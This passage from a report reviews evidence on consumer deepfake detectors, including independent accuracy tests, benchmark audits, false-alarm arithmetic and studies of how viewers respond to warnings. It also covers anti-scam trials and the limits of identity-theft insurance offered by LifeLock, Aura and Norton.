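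The newspaper's results for audio were more encouraging. Of the seven tools that could check audio, Sensity and Resemble.ai did best, identifying synthetic voices and music even after heavy alteration. The few tools that accepted video had mixed results. The article gives no scores and names only some of the tools, so readers can't check the ranking or calculate an error rate. But DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, set out to try three free voice detectors, one of them from Hiya, and wrote that journalists still lacked a dependable tool.

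In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) had two professional investigators test six tools that anyone can use in a browser, at University College Dublin. Three were AI classifiers, which return a verdict. On 90 fake and 60 real images, FaceOnLive caught 70 percent of the fakes, Bitmind 52 percent and DecopyAI 48 percent, and none wrongly flagged more than 8 percent of the real images. None of the three caught any of the ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Their confidence scores were sometimes high even when they were wrong, so users could not rely on the scores to spot errors.

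The other three tools were forensic platforms, which highlight irregularities in a picture and leave the user to judge whether it is fake. On a separate set of 100 images, the investigators using these tools caught 83 to 87 percent of the fakes. They also mistook 30 to 62 percent of the real images for fakes, because harmless compression and editing leave irregularities too. Ordinary users are unlikely to do better than these trained professionals.

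Before the classifiers ran, one investigator judged the same 150 images without knowing the answers, using only zoom, and was right on 94 percent. The best classifier was right on 79 percent. When the investigator and a classifier agreed, they were right 97 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the investigator was right at least 83 percent of the time. The paper concludes that experienced investigators are the most reliable resource for detection, but one person's score cannot support such a general claim. In a later conference abstract, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) claim only that this investigator scored higher than the classifiers, and they recommend the tools only for a first look.

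### What a high benchmark score can mean

These tests each used a few hundred items at most, except Deepfake-Eval-2024 and perhaps the newspaper's test. Developers prefer benchmarks, which are standard test sets with thousands of items and give more precise scores, but a precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong skill.

In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), from Drexel University and Adobe Research, devised a simple way to check whether benchmarks require forensic skill, meaning a specific ability to recognize traces of forgery. They took large models trained on ordinary video, images or speech, with no training on deepfakes. They left these models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top, which cannot learn new ways of analyzing the media. If the classifier nearly matches detectors that specialists built for the task,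 much of the benchmark can be solved without forensic skill.

The simple classifier nearly matched the best specialist detectors. On a video benchmark with 31 generators, it had an average AUC of 0.885, compared with 0.898 for the best specialist, although it had seen fakes from only one of those generators during training. On a benchmark of faked faces, its AUC was 0.797, compared with 0.830 for the best specialist. For speech, its equal error rate (the rate at the threshold where a detector makes both kinds of error equally often) was 4.8 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for the best specialist.

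A model not trained on deepfakes can still tell them from real videos if the two differ in some other way. In a hypothetical benchmark where all the fake videos had smoother motion than the real ones, any model that represents motion well would separate them. A specialist detector could do the same, and its score would look like evidence of forensic skill, even though both models would miss a scammer's video that moved naturally.

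The averages also hid large differences between generators. The simple video classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on the generator it had trained on but only 0.63 on Wan, another video generator. In a test on English speech from 84 generators, the average detection rate was 89 percent, but the rate for fakes from Deepgram was only 39 percent. Scammers don't use generators in the same proportions as a benchmark, and they can choose one whose fakes detectors often miss.

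Pagon and colleagues examined only one recent benchmark for each type of media, and their 84-generator speech test contained no real recordings, so it could not measure false alarms. A similar score also does not prove that the specialist detectors rely on the same shallow cues, since two systems can reach the same result in different ways. Even a shallow cue helps customers as long as it appears in scam videos. But the audit does make a high benchmark score weaker evidence that a detector will protect well against next year's scams.

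### Paid and free detectors

Paid detectors usually beat free ones. In the test by Deshmukh and colleagues, the median Matthews coefficient was 0.32 for commercial services, 0.20 for general-purpose AI models and 0.06 for open-source detectors. In the Purdue test, the best commercial image tools had an AUC of about 0.96, while no academic detector exceeded 0.75. Three detectors from a program run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did even worse, and one classified 99 percent of the fake images as real. That program had ended some time before the test, while companies have a reason to keep retraining their models on recent fakes. Lin and colleagues suggest that this retraining explains much of the difference.

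A test by two employees of Sumsub, which sells identity verification, supports the same conclusion. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) generated more than 500,000 face-swapped images with two popular programs and ran six open-source detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60, and compressing or sharpening the images could reduce performance further. Pirogov and Artemev tested no commercial products, including Sumsub's, and Sumsub benefits if customers conclude that free software does not work. But they released their code and data for others to check, and Chandra and colleagues, at a nonprofit, had found much the same weakness.

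Paid tools have a smaller advantage on video. In the Purdue test, the best commercial detector, Hive, had an AUC of 0.78, and the best academic detector had 0.74. GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 0.85, although it was given only ten still frames from each video. Information about famous political fakes in its training data may have helped. Such information would not help it detect a cloned voice of someone's mother, and even GPT-5 classified 37 percent of the fake videos as real at the standard threshold.

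Much of what customers pay for may be recent training data rather than a better method. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025), Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, graduate students at the Georgia Institute of Technology, trained freely available image models on 60 percent of the Deepfake-Eval-2024 images. Their best models classified 81 percent of the remaining images correctly. The best commercial model had scored 82 percent, and labeling every image fake would have scored 61 percent. The comparison favors the students because their models were trained on images from the same collection, which the companies had not seen. But the students used an existing approach that had previously scored 63 percent, and they improved it through careful tuning.

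A household cannot easily repeat these tests. The open-source detectors tested are files meant for programmers, often trained on outdated data and unsupported, so a working paid service has an advantage. But a high price or a confident sales page does not guarantee accuracy. Four of the nine commercial image tools tested at Purdue were less than 65 percent accurate, although several of the companies in the test advertise 98 percent or more.

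### The detectors in Norton, McAfee and Bitdefender

None of the tests that list all their tools include the detectors that Norton, McAfee or Bitdefender sells to consumers. The New York Times names only some of the tools it tested and doesn't give scores for each product, so its article wouldn't show how well these detectors perform even if it had tested them. Unless another laboratory has measured them, buyers have no independent figure for the sensitivity or specificity of the detectors in these companies' suites.

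Results for other products are a poor guide to how well the bundled detectors work. The results for Hive and Reality Defender come from tests on images, while the bundled detectors rely mainly on sound. Independent evidence on sound is the most limited, consisting of one set of labels that partly depended on commercial detectors and one newspaper test without scores. Laptop detectors also run smaller models than cloud services do, and Gen's check for scam intent reduces false alarms but increases misses. Because these differences have opposing effects, the bundled products could be better or worse than the services in the table.

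A fair test would not be especially difficult. A laboratory could play recent scam videos on a supported PC, together with genuine interviews and harmless clips with synthetic narration, and count the warnings. A few hundred scam videos would be enough, but the laboratory would have to play about 3,000 harmless ones without a single false alarm to show with reasonable confidence that a scanner wrongly interrupts fewer than one in 1,000. A program could play the videos, and the companies could publish the results by product version and date. Until someone publishes such results, customers who pay extra for a suite because of its deepfake detector won't know how accurate the detector is.

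## From a warning to a prevented loss

An accurate detector can still be wrong in most of its warnings if it scans everything a person watches and few of the videos are scams. Suppose one video in 1,000 is a scam deepfake, and the detector correctly classifies 96 percent of the fakes and 96 percent of the real videos. Out of 100,000 videos, it flags 96 of the 100 fakes and 3,996 of the 99,900 real ones. Only 96 of its 4,092 warnings, about 2 percent, are correct.

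### Rare fakes and false alarms

Bayes' rule gives this share for any detector. If *p* is the base rate, then

*share of warnings that are correct* = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

The last term in the brackets represents the false alarms. When *p* is tiny, 1 − *p* is close to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct warnings. If the detector in the example caught every fake, the share of its warnings that are correct would rise only from 2.3 to 2.4 percent. Cutting false alarms helps far more. A detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 99.9 percent specificity misses ten fakes instead of four, but about 47 percent of its warnings are correct.

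In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) consider a defense that stops 90 percent of fraudulent interactions and lets 99.9 percent of legitimate ones proceed. They get the same result, that 47 percent of the stopped interactions are fraudulent. If the defense let only 99 percent of legitimate interactions proceed, that share would be 8.3 percent. They point out that the AUC stays the same whatever the base rate, so a buyer can't tell from a high AUC how many warnings will be wrong.

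Stefan Axelsson made this argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that the field still had no clear idea of how low a false-alarm rate must be.

The base rate for an ordinary viewer is uncertain. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which describes the test set for a public detection contest, suggested that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake. At one in a million, even the detector with 99.9 percent specificity would be right in only about one warning in 1,100. Scam deepfakes are surely more common now, though one in 1,000 may still be too high for someone who rarely sees investment advertising. At that rate, a person who watches 50 videos a day would see a scam deepfake about every 20 days. The 96 percent detector would give this person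 two false alarms a day, and the 99.9 percent detector would give one every 20 days.

### Scam checks and harmless voice-overs

A check for scam intent improves these odds. The table compares the two detectors above with the hypothetical voice check and scam check described earlier, for 100,000 videos.

| Detector | Scams flagged, of 100 | False alarms, of 99,900 | Correct warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
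| 96% right on both fakes and real videos | 96 | 3,996 | 2.3% |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Voice check alone | 80 | 9,990 | 0.8% |
| Voice check, then scam check | 72 | 200 | 26% |

The 200 false alarms in the last row are based on an average mix of harmless videos, but some harmless videos look much more like scams than others. A licensed fund manager may use a synthetic voice to explain an investment product, promise good returns and link to another site. The voice check would correctly detect the artificial voice, and the scam check would find phrases it was built to find. If 500 of the 100,000 videos were honest ones of this kind and the detector flagged 40 percent of them, it would raise about 200 more false alarms, and only 15 percent of its warnings would be correct. Ho and colleagues therefore want testers to match every attack with a legitimate case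 that has the same urgency, authority or request for money.

A product can avoid being wrong about such a video by stating only that the voice is AI-generated, but that notice may still mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on AI labels, describes an experiment in which people became more skeptical of true claims when a labeled AI image illustrated them. It also reports that labels stating only that AI made a post reduced belief in misleading posts but had little effect on people's intention to engage with them. Labels that warned that a post could mislead were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which tested labels on a text article with a representative sample of British adults, likewise found limited effects beyond perceived accuracy. So if the scam check is accurate, a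 warning that a video looks like a scam will probably do more good than a notice that its voice is synthetic.

### How viewers respond to a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether people disregard a video after learning that it is fake. In two experiments, Americans watched a secretly filmed video in which a fictional official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Some people saw a deepfake and others saw a real recording of an actor. Before the video, some read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, some participants read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

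The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments (275 and 223 people) who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, deepfake | 86% | 63% | 47% |
| Bribery, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
| Eating meat, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

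In a comparison group that saw the bribery video with noise over the confession, the share was 10 percent. The specific warning therefore removed only about half of the deepfake's influence. On the seven-point scale, people who had read the warning still rated guilt 0.60 standard deviations higher than the comparison group did, a medium-sized difference. In the first experiment, with 175 people, the difference was 0.96 standard deviations.

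This is partly because many people did not accept the warning. Between 60 and 82 percent of those who read the specific warning agreed afterward that the video was fake. Even among those who accepted it, 28 of 52 in the first experiment still used the video to conclude that the official was guilty, and 15 of 30 in the third did the same with the influencer. When those 30 explained why they thought the video was fake, 24 mentioned something they had seen in it and only six mentioned the warning. If viewers rely mostly on what they see in a video, warnings may persuade fewer of them as visible flaws disappear.

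These results may not carry over to scams. The groups had only 34 to 100 people each, and nobody had money at stake. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that participants may have treated the video as a clue within an invented story. Someone who learns that a celebrity's investment pitch is fake also has an easier decision than the participants did, because they can keep their money without judging anyone's guilt. But participants read the warning before the video, whereas an antivirus suite shows its notice after the pitch has begun.

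*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports two further experiments in which a specific warning also only partly reduced judgments of guilt. Discrediting the speaker as well did not make the warning more effective. A fuller correction than the sentence or two that fits in a pop-up may work better. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) describes homemade political deepfakes that planted false memories of scandals. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting change in beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception.

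False alarms also do damage. When Clark and Lewandowsky wrongly flagged the real bribery video, the share of participants who relied on it fell from 90 to 66 percent, a drop that would benefit an official who had really taken the bribe. The false warning had little effect on the video about eating meat. The general reminder didn't make people more likely to think the bribery video was fake, but it lowered their ratings of guilt for both the fake and the real version. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such reminders because they may make people distrust all video.

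Phone warnings have had a more realistic test. *(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2024) tested spoken warnings on blind and sighted people in their everyday surroundings and found that people heeded them. For ethical reasons, the imitation scams only asked people to press one, so it is unknown whether the warnings would have stopped anyone from later giving away account details. Bank customers seem less attentive, since only a third of British adults in a vendor-commissioned survey reported by FF News said they read their bank's fraud warnings before paying.

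Warnings also lose their effect over time. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) reviews a trial in which volunteers telephoned 895 past fraud victims and then tried a mock scam on them two or four weeks later. A warning about the type of fraud used in the mock scam appeared to weaken over those weeks, while a warning about a different type did not. In another experiment, the benefit of a short online lesson lasted at least six months, but only with a reminder after three. The Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Uganda IVR Fraud Policy Brief* concludes that the effects of tip-and-warning campaigns fade within months.

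People could also learn to ignore warnings if false alarms are frequent. Clark and Lewandowsky showed each participant only one video, so their experiments cannot show how people would respond to repeated warnings. But the 96 percent detector raises about 42 false alarms for every correct warning, so it would be reasonable for a customer to learn to ignore it.

### When the detector stays silent

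Viewers may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that a video is safe. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarizes research on this "implied truth effect," in which items without a warning gain credibility when others carry one, even after researchers explain how the labeling works. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment on AI images in which labels made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. By the same logic, a detector could lend credibility to a scam that uses a real actor.

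*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that finding no signs of manipulation does not show that media is authentic, because it may come from a generator the detector has never seen. The risk of false reassurance is greatest with a stand-alone checker. Suppose that half of the videos people submit are fake and that the checker has 70 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity. Out of 100 videos, it clears 45 real ones and 15 fakes, so a quarter of the videos it clears are fake. An automatic scanner can also reassure people when it has not run at all, for example because the video is muted or the site is not covered.

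### Blocked calls and abandoned payments

Most scam attempts fail even without protective software. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers contacted older adults in the name of an invented government agency about a supposed breach of their retirement account. Of those contacted, 68.5 percent did not engage, and another 15.1 percent engaged but gave nothing away. The remaining 16.4 percent engaged without skepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them provided personal information. Blocking 100 of these contacts would therefore have prevented about 12 disclosures, and not every disclosure leads to a theft. For the same reason, Gen's count of detections doesn't measure how many losses were prevented.

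A British call-blocking project shows how such counts become large estimated savings. National Trading Standards' *Call Blocking* (2021) reports that 1,084 devices stopped 99 percent of scam and nuisance calls and that the project saved £20.2 million, or £32 for every pound spent. About £13 million of this comes from multiplying the number of devices by 4.4 years of use (a figure from the device's maker), an average annual loss of £3,028 before installation, and a blocking rate of 91 percent. The rest comes from estimates of health costs and emotional harm.

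The calculation assumes that every household would have lost the same amount in each of those years and that losses fall in proportion to blocked calls. But people often apply for a call blocker after an unusually bad experience, so their losses would probably have fallen anyway. One applicant had lost £100,000, almost a fifth of all the losses that applicants quantified. National Trading Standards knew about this problem, because its separate estimate of the gain in wellbeing deducts 27 percent for changes that would have happened anyway, but its formula for financial savings has no such deduction. All 529 people surveyed after three months reported no losses, which is encouraging, but the project had no control group.

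Even a trial with a control group can measure the wrong thing. In a 2014 randomized trial for Ofcom, the British communications regulator, joining the national do-not-call register cut nuisance calls by about a third, according to the Scottish Government's *Effectiveness of actions to reduce harm from nuisance calls in Scotland*. About a third of nuisance calls came from companies that follow the rules, so registration probably stopped those and left the scammers' calls.

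Payment warnings reach customers closer to the point of loss. The Australian bank NAB counted $48.5 million in payments that customers abandoned in 2024 after it introduced alerts, according to The Paypers' *NAB adopts scam warnings and drives USD 48 mln in abandoned payments*. That total can include legitimate purchases, payments that customers completed later by another route, and scams they would have recognized anyway.

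### Trials that measured payments

The best evidence that a warning can stop people from paying scammers comes from paper mail. US postal inspectors intercept envelopes that people send to known scam addresses. In *Calling all fraud fighters!*, Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026) used the return addresses to identify 2,253 victims and randomly assigned them to receive nothing, a single letter, or the letter and a series of follow-up mailings. The letter and follow-ups together reduced the share of victims who sent another payment over the next four months by five percentage points (p = 0.029).

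*Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (Langton, Preble and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28.6 percent of the control group paid again, compared with 26.2 percent of people who got one letter and 23.5 percent of those who got a series. The difference for one letter is small enough to be chance. The series cut the rate by a relative 17.9 percent, although a later conference abstract, *A Fraud Awareness Mail Campaign Significantly Reduces Rates of Revictimization* (DeLiema, Brannock and colleagues, 2024), put the reduction at 22.4 percent. Repetition seems to have helped here, perhaps because the letter correctly told people that they had already paid a scammer.

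It is less clear whether the mailings saved much money, because the trial counted envelopes and did not add up the amounts inside. In databases that inspectors seized from four scam operations, victims who had paid more than 20 times were 9 percent of victims but accounted for 62 percent of the losses. The mailings did not visibly reduce the number of heavy payers in the trial. Among long-term victims, 11 of 570 in the control group paid six or more times during the four months, compared with 13 of 539 who received the full series.

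A mass message from a Danish bank had no detectable effect on fraud. In September 2020, Spar Nord warned customers over 40 about callers who pretend to be from the bank, the police or the tax office. Jensen and colleagues compared customers above and below the age limit during the six months before and after the message. Of the 247 fraud cases they studied, 149 involved phone calls roughly like those the bank had described. With so few cases, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The customers also read the message on an ordinary day, perhaps months before a scammer called.

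*ShieldUp!* (2025) reports a randomized trial of a scam-awareness game with 3,000 people in India, but the trial measured how well players could identify scams, up to 21 days later, rather than their losses. Li and Meng (2023), in *How to Combat Cyber Scams?*, registered a much larger trial on a Chinese payment platform. They planned to give each of about 150,000 users one of five kinds of reminder, delay or payment block, and to record fraud complaints and the amounts involved. With no untreated group, the trial would have allowed them to rank the five but not to compare them with doing nothing. The registry entry lists no results.

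No published trial appears to have tested whether a consumer deepfake detector reduces the money its users lose.

### A trial of a deepfake detector

Ho and colleagues propose a suitable measure. The attack prevention rate (APR) is the share of attacks that fail before the victim complies, and a product's contribution is the difference between that rate with and without the product:

ΔAPR = APR(with the product) − APR(control group)

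If 88 percent of scam attempts would fail without the product and 92 percent fail with it, the product raises the failure rate by four percentage points, however many attempts it detects. A warning that comes after the payment does not count as preventing the loss. The same measure applies to defenses that don't use a detector. When a scammer impersonated a Ferrari executive, for example, the target stopped the scam by asking the caller about something the target and the real executive both knew.

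An antivirus company could run the trial when it introduces a new detector, by randomly choosing which customers get it first and which get it a year later. Both groups would have the rest of the suite. Running the detector silently in the control group would give richer data, but the company would then be letting customers fall for scams that its software had detected. A phased release avoids this because the control group doesn't have the detector yet.

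The main outcome should be money lost to scams of any kind, taken from bank records if customers agree and otherwise from a survey. A scammer whose video fails may telephone the same person later, and a count limited to deepfakes would miss any resulting loss. The analysis should include everyone assigned to the detector, even people whose computers never ran a scan, because they paid for it too. It should also record false alarms, abandoned legitimate payments and how many people switched the feature off. Ho and colleagues recommend comparing four conditions: no automated defense, media detection alone, analysis of the interaction alone, and both together. Because many suites already check messages for scams, comparing the last two would show whether detecting the deepfake adds any protection.

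The trial would have to be large. If 1 percent of customers normally lost money in a year and the detector reduced that to 0.8 percent, researchers would need about 35,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting past victims would reduce that to about 1,200 people in each group, at the rates in the mail trial, but the result would apply only to people who had already lost money to a scam. Either design would probably need more people to estimate the dollars saved reliably, because losses vary so much from victim to victim.

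## Identity monitoring, insurance and removal of fakes

When a deepfake gets past the detector, the customer still has the subscription's credit alerts, leaked-data alerts, insurance and help from a restoration specialist. Companies designed these services for identity theft, in which a thief uses stolen personal details to pass as the customer. A deepfake can play a part in that crime, as when someone with a stolen Social Security number uses a fake face to get through a lender's video check. But in the investment scams and family-emergency calls that detectors are meant to catch, the scammer tricks the customer into sending money. Identity plans offer much less protection against these scams, and their advertised million-dollar insurance generally doesn't cover the losses.

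### Alerts and restoration help

Credit monitoring alerts customers when a lender asks a credit bureau for their file or reports a new account in their name. According to Norton's *Features of LifeLock Core, Advanced and Total*, the cheapest LifeLock plan reports lenders' inquiries at two bureaus, and the next plan up monitors all three. Customers can sometimes stop a thief from getting a loan after an inquiry alert, if the lender takes time to decide and they call at once, but a new-account alert comes too late to prevent the account from being opened.

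The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed these services in 2017 and concluded in *Identity Theft Services* that credit monitoring helps people detect new accounts opened in their name but does not prevent them or address misuse of existing accounts. Many people don't realize that it won't alert them to fraudulent charges on a card they already have, according to GAO's *How Useful Are Identity Theft Services?* (2017). LifeLock partly fills this gap with alerts about bank and card activity, covering two accounts on its cheapest plan and an unlimited number on its most expensive. These alerts arrive after the money has moved, so customers who sent it themselves learn nothing new from them.

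Leaked-data alerts can come earliest. The service searches breach records and illicit websites for the customer's details, and a customer alerted to a leaked password can change it before anyone uses it. The alert does not remove the data, so its value depends on what the customer does next. GAO was less sure that this kind of monitoring reduces identity theft.

Norton says LifeLock's "social media monitoring" checks the customer's own accounts for changed settings and risky links. It would not find a fake of the customer on a stranger's page, though the name might suggest that it would.

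After a theft, restoration specialists deal with lenders and credit bureaus for the victim, who typically grants them a limited power of attorney, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in *Identity Theft Protection Services*. That can save the victim many hours of paperwork if a thief has opened several accounts, but it cannot recover a wire transfer. If the specialists fail, LifeLock's restoration guarantee provides only a refund of up to 12 months' subscription.

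The more expensive LifeLock plans include one service that can help before a customer pays a scammer. Customers can show a suspicious message to an AI adviser or describe a call to a human one. Like Bitdefender's RealCheck, the service helps only people who already have some doubt.

### What a credit freeze stops

A credit freeze acts earlier than most alerts and doesn't depend on a quick response. It keeps new lenders from seeing a person's credit file, and a lender that can't see the file will normally refuse the application, however convincing the applicant's fake face or voice. GAO described freezes as low-cost in 2017, and a 2018 federal law made them free. GAO's *Data Breaches* (2019) lists a freeze among the free steps people can take themselves. They have to place it separately at Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, and lift it before they apply for credit.

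A free credit freeze protects against new credit accounts better than paid monitoring does. It does not stop a thief from using an existing card, filing a false tax return to collect a refund, or opening an account with a company that never checks credit files. Neither a freeze nor monitoring helps against most deepfake scams, such as fake investment videos or cloned voices on the phone, in which the customer makes the transfer.

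LifeLock also sells an Identity Lock, which locks the customer's TransUnion file and blocks payday loans. Norton warns that these locks reopen if the customer downgrades or cancels. A credit freeze stays in place until the person who placed it lifts it, so a household that has frozen its files at all three credit bureaus can cancel LifeLock without reopening them.

### Insurance for stolen money

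LifeLock advertises up to $3 million of coverage per adult on its most expensive plan, with $1 million for stolen funds, $1 million for personal expenses such as lost wages, and $1 million for lawyers and experts. It advertises $1.05 million on its cheapest plan, but $1 million of that is for lawyers and experts, and the limit for stolen funds is $25,000.

LifeLock's *Certificate of Insurance* (2025) gives the terms for members in New York. The insurer, State National, reimburses stolen funds only if someone other than the customer started the transfer without authority and the theft involved identifying details such as a Social Security number. Under a separate exclusion, State National will not pay if a "dishonest act" led the customer to transfer money, buy gift cards for someone else or reveal an account code. The policy therefore does not cover a viewer who wires savings to a fake Elon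 Musk or a customer who reads a security code to a deepfake of a bank employee.

The exclusion does not apply to disclosures made under duress, which the certificate defines as threats, violence or other action that forces people to act against their will or better judgment. This exception might cover a parent who hears a child's cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call, but the stolen-funds coverage still requires somebody else to have started the transfer. On that wording, a parent who reads out a bank code under threat has a better claim than one who wires the ransom.

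The certificate also excludes any loss involving cryptocurrency, which many celebrity deepfakes promote. It excludes losses from the customer's negligence, which includes failing to review each account statement at least once every twelve months. The customer must notify LifeLock within 90 days of discovering the theft, file a police report and seek a refund from the bank first. The certificate also excludes mental anguish, so a person humiliated by a sexual deepfake could not claim for distress.

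Aura, a competing identity-protection company, uses different wording with much the same effect. Aura's *$1M Insurance Summary of Benefits* (2025) begins its list of covered events with "fraud or embezzlement perpetrated against the member", which a buyer could easily take to include scams. The definition further down mostly covers instructions that someone else sends in the member's name. The member can recover lost cash only if another person initiated the transfer, and the insurer will not pay if the member voluntarily gave up even part of a password or code.

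Aura's terms are stricter than LifeLock's in other respects. Aura allows one cash-recovery claim in twelve months and caps legal fees at $125 an hour, while LifeLock advertises no limit on incidents or hourly legal fees. These differences don't matter to someone who sent the money themselves.

### Separate coverage for scams

Both companies sell other insurance that pays for some of these losses. LifeLock says its version, Scam Reimbursement, covers customers "tricked into sending money". It pays up to $5,000 on the Advanced plan and $10,000 on Total, and the Core plan doesn't include it. Customers must report the loss within 60 days of discovering it, and the insurer pays only what nobody else will refund. New York residents are not eligible on any plan.

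The insurer behind Scam Reimbursement, HSB, also insures Norton's Genie Scam Protection Pro. HSB's *Stolen Identity Event Group Insurance Summary of Coverage* (2025), written for Genie, covers people who "part voluntarily with money" because of an online scam, up to $10,000 a year after a $100 deductible. But it excludes any fraud in which the customer hands over money expecting to receive a larger amount later. That exclusion applies to almost every fake investment pitch, the type of scam Norton's detector is built to recognize. LifeLock customers have a different policy, but they may want to check it for the same clause.

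A family-emergency call fits the Genie policy better, though not perfectly. The scam must take place at least partly through a computer or connected device, which includes a smartphone but probably not an ordinary landline. The policy also excludes gifts to individuals, and an insurer could argue that money for a supposed grandson's bail was a gift. The customer could respond that the scammer deceived them about who would receive the money, which is how the policy defines an online scam.

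HSB's insurance may not cover blackmail with a sexual deepfake made from public photographs. It covers threats to spread content "from a member's device, system or data", and the blackmailer may have taken nothing from any of these. Even where the coverage applies, HSB normally has to approve the payment in advance.

Aura's add-on has a higher limit of $50,000 a year, with a lifetime limit of $205,000. *Cyber Insurance for individuals and families, up to $50,000 a year* gives the example of a caller who impersonates a bank's fraud department and persuades the customer to wire $4,200. The add-on also covers therapy and temporary relocation after sustained online harassment, which might help some victims of sexual deepfakes. Aura does not list the price on that page and asks customers to call.

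Aura's description of its cryptocurrency coverage contradicts itself. One of its examples is a customer who loses $7,500 in ether after a phishing scam tricks them into approving a transaction on a US-based exchange. Further down, the same page lists losses on a cryptocurrency exchange among the policy's exclusions.

| Coverage | Thief moves the money | Customer is tricked into sending it | Limit |
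|---|---|---|---|
| LifeLock identity theft insurance, New York terms | Yes | No | $25,000, $100,000 or $1 million a year |
| LifeLock Scam Reimbursement | Yes | Yes, outside New York | $5,000 or $10,000 |
| Norton Genie Scam Protection Pro | Yes | Yes, but not for a promised larger return | $10,000 a year |
| Aura identity theft insurance | Yes, one claim in 12 months | No | $1 million a year |
| Aura Cyber Insurance | Yes | Yes | $50,000 a year |

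Every "yes" in the table is subject to the exclusions, and to the bank's refusal to refund the money.

People need insurance for the rare loss that empties a retirement account, since most can absorb a loss of a few hundred dollars. As the postal inspectors' databases showed, a small share of victims can account for most of the money lost. LifeLock correctly points out that its scam limits far exceed the median loss, but that comparison is a poor guide to the insurance's value. A customer on LifeLock Advanced who loses $80,000 would get back at most $5,000.

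Low limits make sense for the insurer, because it cannot easily check what a customer believed when sending the money, and generous coverage could make people less careful. The arrangement also suits the seller of the subscription, because it can advertise the large figure, which applies to the rarer case, and charge extra to cover the scams its own advertising warns about. Higher limits do exist. HSB's *Stolen Identity Event Group Insurance Summary of Benefits* (2025), for plans offered through Equifax, lists limits of $5,000 for online scams on some plans and $50,000 on others.

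### LifeLock's settlements and the government reviews

LifeLock became famous for advertisements in which it displayed its chief executive's Social Security number and dared thieves to use it. In 2010 it paid $12 million to settle charges by the FTC and nearly three dozen state attorneys general that its advertising was deceptive, according to CIO's *LifeLock pays $100M to settle FTC complaint of more false advertising*. An accompanying court order prohibited deceptive advertising and required the company to secure its customers' data.

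Five years later the FTC was back. FTC (2015) alleged that LifeLock had broken the order in four ways:

- It had no adequate program to protect customers' Social Security, card and bank account numbers, from at least October 2012 to March 2014.
- During that period it advertised that it protected the data as well as a financial institution would.
- From January 2012 to December 2014 it falsely promised alerts "as soon as" it received any sign of identity theft.
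- It failed to keep the records that the order required.

LifeLock first said it would fight the case, then agreed to pay $100 million. At the time, this was the largest award the FTC had obtained for violation of one of its orders. Up to $68 million of it could go to customers in a class action over the same conduct. The commissioners approved the settlement three to one.

The charge about alerts concerned the core of the product, since a warning that arrives days late may miss the only chance to stop a loan. Customers could hardly have discovered the delay themselves, because they know when the company alerted them but not when it received the first sign of trouble. LifeLock settled these allegations, which predate its purchase by the company now called Gen and don't show how quickly its alerts arrive today.

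Neither case measured how much fraud LifeLock prevented. GAO found that the government, a large buyer of such services, didn't know how much fraud they prevented either. After hackers stole personnel records from the Office of Personnel Management, the agency awarded two contracts worth about $240 million for identity theft services, GAO reported. Only 13 percent of the people affected enrolled, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In 2017, GAO recommended that the White House budget office analyze how effective the services were compared with the alternatives.

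Congress had also required $5 million of insurance for each person. In a 2019 passage quoted by MeriTalk, GAO said that this amount was probably unnecessary and warned that it would "likely mislead consumers about the benefit of the product" and push up coverage amounts across the market. LifeLock now publishes a comparison showing its $3 million of coverage against Aura's $1 million, while Aura advertises $5 million on its family plan. The policies contain no evidence that ordinary victims come near these limits.

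GAO's 2019 follow-up again concluded that identity theft services don't prevent fraud. It drew on existing studies and on interviews with 35 experts, whom GAO did not choose as a representative sample, so it is better evidence of how the services work than of how much money they save. An agency that buys monitoring after a breach could gather evidence on savings quite cheaply by offering some of the affected people paid monitoring and others help with freezing their credit, then comparing their losses a year later.

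### Searching for fakes of the customer

Loti and Vermillio, two American companies, sell likeness monitoring, which began with celebrities and their agents.

Face matching generally starts with a neural network that converts a picture of a face into a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train the network so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists, even if the lighting or hairstyle differs. The software then compares the customer's list, *a*, with the list for each face it finds online, *b*:

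*similarity* = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

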